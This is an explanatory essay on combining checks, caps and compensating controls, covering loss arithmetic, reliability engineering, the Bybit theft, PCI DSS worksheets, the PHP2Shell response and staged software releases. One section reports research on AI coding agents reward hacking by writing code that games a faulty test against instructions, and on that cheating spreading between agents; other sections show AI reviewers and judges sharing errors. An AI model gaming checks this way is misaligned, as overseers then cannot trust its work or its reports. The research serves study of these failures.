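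### What cannot be undone

Some actions have no true reversal once they take effect, and compensating actions repair only part of the harm:

| Action | What can be done afterwards | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A settled payment | Ask for the money back, or compensate the victim | The thief may keep the money |
| A sent message | Send a correction | The recipient may have read the first message and acted on it |
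| A disclosed password | Change it | Whatever somebody did with it before the change |
| Disclosed medical records | Ask the recipient to delete them | The recipient may keep a copy and knows the contents |

Physical harm belongs in the same group. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that injures someone while operating a robot.

Victims of fraud can sometimes recover money even when nobody can reverse the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to reimburse customers who are tricked into making a payment within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The thief still has the money, so reimbursement shifts the loss from the victim to the banks rather than undoing it.

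Some email programs hold each message for a few seconds before sending it so that the sender can cancel it with an "undo send" button. A longer delay would let senders catch more mistakes but would be annoying in a conversation.

Disclosure is harder to delay because a program can reveal data through many small requests that look like normal work. An organisation could hold a large export for review, but it can hardly delay every web page an agent opens. Restricting what the agent can read is a better way to protect data that must stay private.

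## How much a check and a limit protect together

A company that wants to lose less money to bad transfers can improve its check or lower its cap. To compare the two, it can estimate the expected loss per year:

N × m × E[min(X, L)]

N is the number of bad transfers attempted in a year and m is the miss rate, so N × m is the number that get through. X is what a missed transfer would cost without a cap, and L is the cap. The company loses the smaller of X and L on each missed transfer, and E means the average over all missed transfers.

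Suppose thieves attempt 100 bad transfers a year and the check misses 5% of them. Nine in ten missed transfers cost $1,000 each and the rest cost $1,000,000 each, so the average loss per missed transfer is $100,900. Capping each transfer at $10,000 reduces that average to $1,900.

| Safeguards | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Check only | 5 × $100,900 | $504,500 |
| Check with half the miss rate | 2.5 × $100,900 | $252,250 |
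| Original check and a $10,000 cap | 5 × $1,900 | $9,500 |
| The same, but one miss in ten also disables the cap | 5 × (0.9 × $1,900 + 0.1 × $100,900) | $59,000 |

Without the cap, the company would have to cut its miss rate from 5% to just under 0.1% to get the same protection. That would be hard to achieve, given that Anthropic's two-stage classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions.

The cap works so well because the $1,000,000 transfers, though only a tenth of those missed, make up 99% of the expected loss. If every missed transfer cost $1,000, the cap would save nothing, and halving the miss rate would save half the loss. In this example, the cap would also block few honest transfers if most are around $1,000, since it can be set at ten times that amount and still stop the $1,000,000 transfers.

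Rare losses are easy to overlook. The company should expect a million-dollar loss once every two years on average, and about 61% of years will have none. In a typical year without one, it loses about $5,000 and has no obvious reason to want a cap.

The formula treats N as fixed, although a cap may send thieves elsewhere and a weak check may attract them. L has to cover everything a thief can take after one miss, however many payments he makes, so with a token bucket it would be B + rT. The formula also gives only an average loss, which understates how much a company with $800,000 in the bank should care about a million-dollar loss, because that loss could bankrupt it.

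### When one failure defeats both safeguards

In the last row of the table, a miss sometimes disables the cap. This could happen if the thief steals an administrator's log-in, which passes the check and lets him raise the cap. Such misses happen only once every two years but account for $50,450 of the $59,000.

Lowering the cap from $10,000 to $1,000 hardly helps, reducing the expected loss only to $54,950. If the company instead halves the share of misses that disable the cap, for instance by requiring a second person to approve any increase, the expected loss falls to $34,250.

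Reliability engineers call the share of failures that hit all the redundant parts at once the beta factor, or β. Karl Fleming proposed it in 1975 for nuclear reactors. If each of two pumps fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is about

((1 − β)p)² + βp

The first term covers independent failures that coincide, and the second covers common causes, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake on both pumps. Suppose each pump fails one time in 100. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail one time in 10,000. With a beta factor of 5%, both fail about one time in 1,700. A third pump would improve this only to about one in 2,000, because a common cause would stop it too.

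For sensors and valves in industrial safety systems, engineers commonly use beta factors between 1% and 10%. They choose a lower value if the parts are physically separate and have different designs, and if different people maintain them.

The process industries, such as oil and chemicals, use a stricter method called layers of protection analysis. Engineers estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply that by the probability that each safeguard fails. For example, suppose the control system lets a tank fill too high once every ten years, an operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. The tank would then overflow once in 10,000 years.

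Engineers may include a safeguard in this calculation only if it can prevent the accident by itself, can be tested, and is independent of whatever started the problem and of every other safeguard in the calculation. If the alarm in the example uses the same level gauge as the control system, a broken gauge can both cause the overfilling and silence the alarm. The engineers then have to leave the alarm out, and the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years.

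In December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England stuck, and the alarms that relied on it did not sound. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held it in its operating position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. The alarms were not independent of the gauge, and a proper test would probably have revealed the problem with the switch.

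By the same rule, a bank should not count its daily cap as protection against a stolen log-in if a thief can raise the cap with the log-in alone.

### Separately written programs

Software engineers once hoped to get independent safeguards by having separate teams write the same program. In this approach, called N-version programming, all the versions run side by side and the majority decides the output. It works best if different teams make different mistakes.

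Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

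The programs were good, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of the students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two of these programs failed, compared with 115 such inputs expected if the programs failed independently.

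Using a different agent or language did not prevent shared mistakes. One part of the task was deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is enormous when the points are nearly in a line, even though a much smaller circle would contain them.

The researchers tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Voting corrected errors that only one program in a group made, including those of a program that failed more than 10,000 times. But 32% of the groups failed, on an average of about 416 inputs, because at least two of their programs failed on the same inputs.

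Testing cannot show that versions are independent when failures have to be extremely rare, as Butler and Finelli argued at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To confirm that two versions fail together less than once in a billion hours, a laboratory would have to run them for more than 100,000 years, or run a thousand copies for more than a century.

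### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion from a wallet at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Several employees had to approve each transfer from the wallet, and they approved the thieves' transfer.

They all used a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how the attackers deceived one of its developers, took over his computer and stole temporary keys to the company's cloud account. They then altered the page. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the altered page worked normally except when Bybit was about to make a transfer.

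The page displayed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) describes the different request that the page sent to the employees' hardware signing devices, which replaced the program controlling the wallet with one that gave the attackers full control. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports his account that every signer saw the same false page with the correct address on it.

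If three signers each had an independent 5% chance of missing a bad request, all three would miss it one time in 8,000. Here the signers all looked at the same page, so the chance was close to that of a single signer, and ten more people looking at that page would not have changed it much. One signer who decoded the request with different software could have stopped the theft. The hardware devices received the real request, but such devices often show it as a string of characters that few people can interpret.

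A cap on transfers might not have helped either. If Bybit had written one into the wallet's program, the attackers would have removed it when they replaced the program. The last row of the table describes this case, where the miss also disables the cap. Keeping less money in each wallet would have been a more independent limit, as long as the attackers could not use the same trick on all the wallets before somebody noticed.

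### AI models that check other AI models

Developers often ask one AI model to check another's work. Different companies train different models, so it is tempting to treat them as independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies, which is unfortunate because people would want to use the more accurate models as checkers.

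The researchers also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have made the same mistake.

A later test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not show which one.

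For a check, the most important factor is how often two models are wrong about the same case, even if their wrong answers differ. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by asking nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors, φ, averaged 0.39, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that both models are wrong on exactly the same questions.

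A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. For k models it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models with a correlation (φ) of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models at the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions, while the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent.

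Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on questions from the same collection and got only about two effective votes. They also took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with less accurate models that made different mistakes. The panels became more diverse, but their accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

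People often disagree about these questions, so the models may be less correlated on tasks with clearer answers. Still, Kohli got a similar result, 2.0 effective votes, on a task where models choose the better of two responses.

The same correlation can be put into the transfer example. If two checks each have a miss rate of m, the probability that both miss is

m² + φm(1 − m)

If two checks each miss 5% of bad transfers and their misses are independent, 0.25% of bad transfers get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, 2.1% get past both, more than eight times as many. At that correlation, the second check reduces the expected loss from $504,500 to about $213,000. An independent second check would reduce it to about $25,000, which is still more than the $9,500 expected loss with the cap.

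For small miss rates, φ plays almost the same role as β, so Kohli's correlations of 0.33 to 0.39 are roughly like a beta factor of over 30%. Engineers commonly assume 1% to 10% for industrial sensors. The comparison is loose because the tasks are so different, but it suggests that a second language model adds less protection than a second sensor usually does.

### Reviews of AI-written code

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, in which each request built on the code from the previous ones. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed 16% of the chains and all ten completed another 16%. If the agents had failed independently of one another, the expected number of chains of each kind would have been less than one.

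The researchers then had each model review finished code, half of which was wrong. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted at least 77% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Such a reviewer either misses most mistakes or raises so many false alarms that people would probably start ignoring its warnings.

*Broken by Default* (2026) found better results for security flaws. When models reviewed 89 pieces of vulnerable code that they had written, they recognised 79% as vulnerable. Looking for known kinds of flaw may be easier than deciding whether code does everything it should. But the test included only vulnerable code, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%.

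Using a different model for the second review may help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from using two different models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

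*Built on Broken Assumptions* also tested an outside source of information. After each request that failed hidden tests, the agent received only a message that verification had failed and got one chance to repair its work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Naming the failed tests helped more than repeating the message. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives a likely reason that outside information helps. Without a specification, a reviewing model can only compare the code with itself, and the model may share the misunderstanding that caused the mistake.

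### Cheating that spreads between agents

The loss formula also assumes that one missed action does not lead to more attempts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this assumption can be wrong for AI agents that work together.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. They received programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy a test and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Once the team's shared record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

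A small extension of the formula shows why this matters. Suppose every bad action that gets through prompts R more attempts, and the check misses the same share of those. The total number that get through, S, is then m(N + RS), which gives

S = Nm / (1 − mR)

A better check helps more when bad actions spread. With 100 initial attempts, a 5% miss rate and R equal to 10, the total is 10, compared with 5 if nothing spread. Halving the miss rate reduces the total to 3.3, so the loss falls by two thirds rather than half. If R reaches 20 at the original 5% miss rate, the formula has no finite answer, and the cheating spreads until the agents run out of work or somebody stops them.

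A good check did not completely stop the spread of cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record. Of the 172 agents that then saw it, 59 cheated. Removing rejected work from the record might help, but Vaid has not tested this.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but ended at 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

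In teams of agents, warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. Of the agents that were warned, 20% copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. This is a reason to check work before other agents can see it.

The results may not apply to all agents. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The tasks were also unusual because every honest solution failed a test, so a teammate's cheat was the only example of code that passed. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

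### Whether a backstop makes the first check careless

People who know there is a cap may pay less attention to the check. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made a similar argument about guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that this could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. Having more guards makes it more likely that one of them works for the terrorists. Each guard may also do less because he expects the others to act. An organisation that feels safer may also take more risks.

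Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how much each guard slackens, and that nobody had published data on this. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn compared this with models in which each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the chance of stopping it is:

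| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers the gentler models more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces. He also mentions ways that adding guards can improve security. A few guards who expect to lose may run away, while a larger force may stand and fight. With more guards, a facility can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for one traitor to cause a disaster.

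Other replies were also divided. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force and found that traitors could make additional guards counterproductive. Slackening because guards felt too safe did not cause this by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to a traitor. A simulation can show that these effects are possible but not how large they are in practice.

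A company can calculate how careless people would have to become before adding a cap to a check increased its losses. In the transfer example, the check misses 5% of bad transfers and the company loses $504,500 a year without a cap. If the company adds the $10,000 cap and the check then stops working, all 100 bad transfers get through, but the expected loss falls to $190,000. If one miss in ten disables the cap, the miss rate would have to rise from 5% to about 43% before the company lost more than it did without the cap.

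This depends on the rare, large losses. If every missed transfer cost $1,000, the cap would save nothing and any carelessness would be a net loss. Thieves might also notice that the check had weakened and try more often.

Bunn recommended using mock attacks to collect data on guards. A company could collect similar data on its check by planting harmless test transfers before and after it introduces a cap and comparing how many the staff miss. If the miss rate rises, the company can put the new figure into the formula.

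Designers sometimes relax a check because there are other safeguards. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, states that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse, since Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude often have their own. This is one reason for Claude not to refuse too much, as refusing an honest request also has a downside. But the constitution absolutely prohibits Claude from assisting with a few kinds of catastrophic harm, such as weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

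This fits the arithmetic, since a looser check is dangerous unless something else limits the loss. Claude can rely less on the other safeguards if they fail on the same requests it does. The findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that another model from the same company will share more of Claude's mistakes than an outside model would.

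## When auditors and standards accept a substitute control

A company can use miss rates and caps to choose its own safeguards. But when a standard requires a particular safeguard, someone else may have to accept the substitute. That person rarely has reliable figures for how often the substitute will fail, so standards set written tests for it to meet.

NIST wrote its test mainly for US government systems. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, covers businesses that store, process or transmit payment card data. *AS 2201*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), contains a test for auditors who examine a US company's controls over its financial reporting.

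| | NIST | PCI DSS | AS 2201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted reasons for the gap | The control is infeasible, not cost-effective or harmful to the organisation's work | A legitimate, documented technical or business constraint | No reason needed |
| What the substitute must do | Provide equivalent or comparable protection | Match the requirement's intent, rigour and level of defence, and go beyond what the standard already requires | Prevent or detect a material misstatement |
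| Who decides | Officials who approve the system's security plan | The assessor | The auditor |

An organisation that uses NIST's baselines adapts them to its own systems, which NIST calls tailoring. It must account for every control in the baseline and cannot remove one that a law requires. To replace a control, it looks first in NIST's catalogue and goes elsewhere only if nothing there is suitable. It then records why it could not use the original and how the substitute meets the same need. One control may need several substitutes. For example, clear procedures, training and more frequent audits could together replace an automated tool. A substitute must provide comparable protection, but NIST doesn't define "comparable". The officials who assess the substitute therefore decide how strict to be, and they may work for the organisation that wants it.

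PCI DSS requires a substitute control to go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements, so a company can't count a safeguard that the standard already requires for the same item. It can count one that the standard requires only for a different item, or combine existing safeguards with new ones. The substitute must also address any extra risk from not meeting the original requirement, and an assessor must re-evaluate it every year. The PCI Security Standards Council (2012) explained that it does not approve substitutes itself because it is not on site and cannot review the rest of the company's security.

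Under AS 2201, an auditor who finds a weakness in a company's controls considers how likely it is to let an error into the accounts and how large the error could be. An error is material if it is big enough to matter to investors. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error, the company has a "material weakness", and the auditor cannot consider its controls effective. A compensating control can prevent that conclusion only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material error.

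Suppose an error of $500,000 would be material, and one clerk both enters and approves supplier invoices. To make up for this, the finance director compares spending with the budget each month and investigates any excess above $100,000. Her review isn't precise enough, because false invoices for $90,000 a month would add up to $1.08 million in a year without triggering an investigation. If she investigated any excess above $40,000, at most $480,000 a year could get past her, assuming the budget was accurate and she never missed an excess.

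AS 2201 is the closest of the three to the engineering sense of a compensating control, because whether a substitute is acceptable depends on how much harm it lets through. An auditor might accept a hard cap of $30,000 a month on the clerk's approvals, even though it would still allow $360,000 of false invoices a year. The auditor would report the weakness to management but might not call it material. The exception is fraud by senior managers, which is a sign of a material weakness at any amount. PCI DSS would probably not accept this kind of limit. If it requires a company to encrypt card numbers, a limit on how many numbers a thief can steal does not provide a similar level of defence.

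### A worksheet for an old server

A company that wants to use a compensating control under PCI DSS has to fill in a worksheet with six fields. Suppose a chain of garden centres runs its tills from an old server. Staff manage the server over the company's network with a program that sends their passwords unencrypted. PCI DSS requires encryption here, because anyone monitoring the network could otherwise read the passwords.

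The company proposes to put a small computer, the gateway, between the staff and the server. Its worksheet might look like this:

| Field | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Constraints | The program cannot encrypt passwords. Its maker has gone out of business, and the till software does not run on newer servers. |
| Definition of compensating controls | Staff connect to the gateway over an encrypted link. The gateway passes their commands to the server through a one-metre cable in a locked cabinet. The server refuses administrative connections from anywhere else. |
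| Objective | The original control stops anyone on the network from reading an administrator's password. The substitute does the same everywhere except on the cable. |
| Identified risk | Someone who opens the cabinet could tap the cable. Someone who takes over the gateway could read the passwords. |
| Validation of compensating controls | A technician recorded network traffic during 20 log-ins and found no readable passwords. She then tried to reach the server from ten other computers and failed. |
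| Maintenance | The network manager repeats both tests every three months and keeps the gateway updated. He gets an alert if anyone opens the cabinet or changes the gateway's settings. New till software will replace the server in March 2028. |

An assessor would probably accept the gateway and locked cabinet as a substitute, because the company has a real constraint and the gateway protects the passwords from the threat that the original requirement addresses. The standard may already require the locked cabinet, but the company can combine it with the gateway, which is new. The assessor would still have to confirm that the gateway works.

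Suppose the company instead proposes longer passwords and account lockouts after several wrong guesses. PCI DSS gives almost exactly this as an example of a substitute that fails. The standard already requires both measures for these passwords, so they are not "above and beyond". They also address the wrong threat, because they make passwords harder to guess but don't stop a thief from reading them on the network.

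The gateway could also fail if the company stopped maintaining it. *PCI DSS Compensating Controls*, a guide by the assessment firm Compass IT Compliance, warns that maintenance is the field companies most often skip. It recommends naming an owner for the control and watching for changes, so that nobody removes it unnoticed.

### Constraint or choice

The garden centre's worksheet depends on its claim that it cannot meet the requirement. Some companies give weaker reasons. In SecureTrust's *Compensating Control Requirements for PCI*, an assessor recalls one company explaining that it "got behind and forgot to re-scan" its systems after fixing them. Another had no budget for the $2 million cost of compliance.

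The forgotten scan does not justify a compensating control, for two reasons. First, poor planning does not count as a constraint, according to *All About INFI*, an undated set of slides by O'Connor and Bloomfield, two managers at the PCI Security Standards Council. The slides also rule out business convenience to please customers. They illustrate the rules with an imaginary requirement that staff cycle to work to limit air pollution. A company shuttle bus in bad weather would be an acceptable substitute, but an employee's quad bike would not. Second, a compensating control cannot make up for a task that the company missed in the past. The council added this clarification in version 4.0 of the standard, published in 2022.

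The $2 million cost is harder to use as a justification. According to Compass IT Compliance, assessors generally do not accept cost alone, so the company would have to explain what technical or operational problem prevents it from finishing the work in time. NIST, however, accepts poor cost-effectiveness as a reason for using a substitute. A substitute could therefore be accepted for a government database but rejected for a shop's card system, even if it protected both equally well.

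Version 4.0 also introduced the customised approach, for companies that could meet a requirement as written but prefer to achieve its objective in another way. Many people confuse this with compensating controls, and in June 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council published guidance on the difference. The council considers the customised approach suitable for companies that have a dedicated risk management function and can design, test and maintain their own controls. The guidance adds no new requirements, according to *PCI DSS*, a summary by the assessment firm Forvis Mazars.

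A company that uses the customised approach must analyse the risk of each control and give the assessor evidence that it works. The assessor then devises tests for the control, because the standard has none for customised controls. If the control does not meet the objective, the company cannot add a compensating control to meet it. But it can use a customised control for one system and a compensating control for another under the same requirement. The garden centre could use its gateway for the old server and a customised control for its website, if it documented each one separately.

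The guidance also repeats that an assessor who helped design or implement a control cannot assess it. This matters because the assessor's judgement is the main protection against a bad substitute. An assessor who overlooked a way around the gateway while designing it would probably overlook it again while assessing it, which would be a common-cause failure. The rule offers less protection where a company may assess itself, since the reviewer may be a colleague of the person who built the substitute.

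A good control can also fail an assessment because its paperwork is incomplete. The council warns that an assessor may be unable to confirm that a control works if the company's documents leave too much out. Without adequate documents, the assessor has no easy way to distinguish a sound safeguard from one that was discussed but never implemented.

### Software that cannot yet be patched

Companies often need a substitute control when they cannot install a security patch for a known flaw, sometimes because the supplier has not released one. PCI DSS gives an example of an acceptable substitute for a flaw that attackers can reach over a network. The company separates the vulnerable system from the rest of its network, lets only the devices that need it connect, and monitors all traffic to it for attacks. The separation limits the damage if an attacker gets in.

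A company may also postpone an available patch. Many retailers freeze system changes during busy periods, in case an update breaks the tills. Compass IT Compliance suggests compensating with more detailed logs, tighter access, immediate alerts when files change, and software that blocks intrusions. These controls must be running when the freeze starts, because the company cannot create evidence of them afterwards.

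Such stopgaps are becoming more important because AI is rapidly speeding up the discovery of flaws, as *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains. People have to fix those flaws, but the foundation that maintains PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, has been receiving more bug reports with about the same number of contributors.

PHP became the main example in October 2026. Researchers had found several bugs in 2024 that nobody could exploit, so the maintainers left them alone. In 2026 another team, with help from AI, worked out how to use them to attack websites. Two of the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take full control of a server.

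The foundation spent months secretly getting patches to the largest web hosts, but someone else had learned of the flaws or found them independently. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attack attempts to 17 October. The foundation announced the flaws publicly on the evening of 20 October and released the patches the next day.

Website owners who did not have the patches had two main stopgaps, filtering traffic and withdrawing access. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reported that Cloudflare, a company that sits between many websites and their visitors, introduced rules at 3:02 a.m. UTC on 21 October to block requests that looked like PHP2Shell attacks. Several governments took websites offline before the patches came out, and Nintendo and others also suspended services, according to *Hundreds of websites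 taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026). TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* named Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the major websites affected.

Withdrawing access works well against attacks from the internet because attackers cannot reach the server. It also blocks every honest visitor, so few organisations can do it for long. Filtering keeps the site open, but it is another preventive check with its own misses and false alarms. An attacker may use a form of the attack that the filter does not recognise, or find a route to the server that bypasses it.

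The risk of false alarms can delay a filter's protection. In November 2026 Cloudflare released six emergency rules for a different flaw, Java4Shell. Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements, shows that the rules started in log mode by default because they might block legitimate requests. In log mode, a filter records suspicious requests but lets them through, so the rules were a detective control rather than a preventive one until customers changed the setting.

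### How well the stopgaps worked

By 30 October there had been no wave of mass hacking. Whittaker attributes this mainly to the secret distribution of patches and to the flaws being hard to exploit. Filters and shutdowns may also have prevented some attacks, but it is difficult to estimate how many because the operators of the websites that closed do not know whether anyone would have attacked them successfully. In early December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

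Cloudflare's public rules arrived more than three days after the first known attack attempts, so they could not have stopped those attempts. Isolation depends less on knowing about a particular flaw. A server that only five office computers can reach is hard to attack from the internet through a PHP flaw, whether or not the flaw is known. However, isolation does not work for a public website, which strangers must be able to reach.

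Stopgaps such as filters also have to be ready before the patch appears. Joviane Jardim, a researcher at the security firm Detectify, told Greig that attackers would compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Greig adds that most attackers can now use AI to build a working attack in less than an hour. According to Arghire, mass attack activity began shortly after the patch was released.

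Even companies that sell filters do not present them as a permanent fix. Traefik Labs sells one, and in *PHP2Shell* (Fodor, 2026) it advised using a filter temporarily and then patching the servers.

A rough calculation shows why the second step matters. Suppose a company has 200 vulnerable servers and patches 50 at the end of each day. It has 200 unpatched servers on the first day, 150 on the second, 100 on the third and 50 on the fourth, or 500 server-days of exposure. If a filter blocks 90% of attacks, the remaining risk is equivalent to 50 server-days without a filter. If the company also has ten old servers that it never patches, they add 3,650 server-days over a year, or the equivalent of 365 with the same filter. Those ten servers carry about seven times as much risk as the other 200. The real difference may be larger, because a year gives attackers more time to find a way past the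 filter.

Many PHP websites are in this position. Jardim estimated that roughly half run versions too old to receive the patches. Their owners have to either upgrade, which can break an old website, or keep relying on a stopgap. Some may not know they have a problem because nobody remembers the server exists. Turning off a server that nobody needs is better than protecting it with a filter.

### Substitutes that become permanent

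A common criticism of compensating controls is that companies treat a temporary measure as a solution, as the old servers illustrate. NIST describes some substitutes as temporary, but PCI DSS sets no end date. According to Compass IT Compliance, a compensating control can stay year after year while the constraint remains and the control still works. The company then has little reason to remove the constraint. In the example, the garden centre plans to replace its server in March 2028, but if it postpones the project, it can submit much the same worksheet again.

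Another criticism is that the paperwork becomes the goal. O'Reilly's *The Art of Compensating Control*, a chapter in a handbook on PCI DSS, observes that these controls often look like a "mythical compliance accelerator", a way to finish a compliance project with little or no effort. It adds that decisions can vary greatly between assessors. This gives companies a reason to look for a lenient one. O'Reilly's earlier edition also warns companies that an assessor who accepts a control today might not accept it a year later, whereas critics worry that substitute controls will stay in place too long.

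There is little data to settle the matter. O'Connor and Bloomfield present some figures from a questionnaire for assessment companies, which counted examples of compensating controls by requirement:

| Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Identifying users and authenticating access | 123 |
| Protecting stored card data | 68 |
| Developing and maintaining secure systems | 45 |
| Testing security regularly | 29 |

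These figures suggest that substitutes are common for log-ins, perhaps because old systems often lack modern ways to authenticate users. But the slides do not show how many assessments the examples came from or how long the substitutes had been in place. They also do not compare thefts at companies with and without substitutes, which would be the best evidence for or against the criticism.

The case for allowing substitutes is that no standard can anticipate every system. The PCI Security Standards Council says companies often use them for old systems or processes that they cannot update. A strict rule would force the garden centre to either close its tills or break the standard. If it broke the standard, it would have less reason to install the gateway, and its passwords would remain readable. Strict rules can also hold back better methods. The council introduced the customised approach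 after companies asked for more flexibility.

A standard could discourage permanent stopgaps without losing this flexibility by requiring an end date for each substitute. By that date, the company would have to remove the constraint or explain to the assessor why it still could not. Brokers have a similar problem when they raise a trading limit temporarily and forget to lower it. FINRA advises them to record the reason and restore the original limit, and the same approach would suit an unpatched server. Some constraints will outlast any reasonable date, such as those on a medical scanner that works well but runs on software its maker no longer supports. A hospital could keep renewing that substitute, but it would have to decide to do so each time.

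## Staged release in software delivery pipelines

Retailers that freeze system changes during busy periods still have to install updates at other times, and some of those updates will have faults. In a staged release, a company first installs a new version on a small share of its machines and continues only if they keep working. This limits how many machines a fault can damage if testing missed it.

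### From code change to live system

A delivery pipeline is the series of mostly automated steps that carries a programmer's change to the machines that will run it. A typical pipeline contains both checks and limits:

| Step | What happens | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Another programmer reads the change | Check |
| Tests | The new code runs on prepared cases | Check |
| Validation | A program tests whether the finished files have the right format | Check |
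| First stage, or "canary" | A few machines get the new version | Limit |
| Later stages | Larger and larger groups get it, with a wait after each | Limit |
| Automatic halt | Monitoring software stops the release if errors rise | Limit |
| Rollback | The machines go back to the old version | Correction |

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, releases its software in stages. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), each team decides in advance which measurements indicate failure. A new version first handles the traffic of Cloudflare's own employees, then that of a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. If a measurement looks wrong at any stage, the system automatically restores the old version.

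How much this helps depends on how long the fault takes to show. Suppose a company has a million machines and releases a new version to 1,000 of them, then to 10,000, 100,000 and finally all of them. The table shows how many machines have a faulty version when the release stops:

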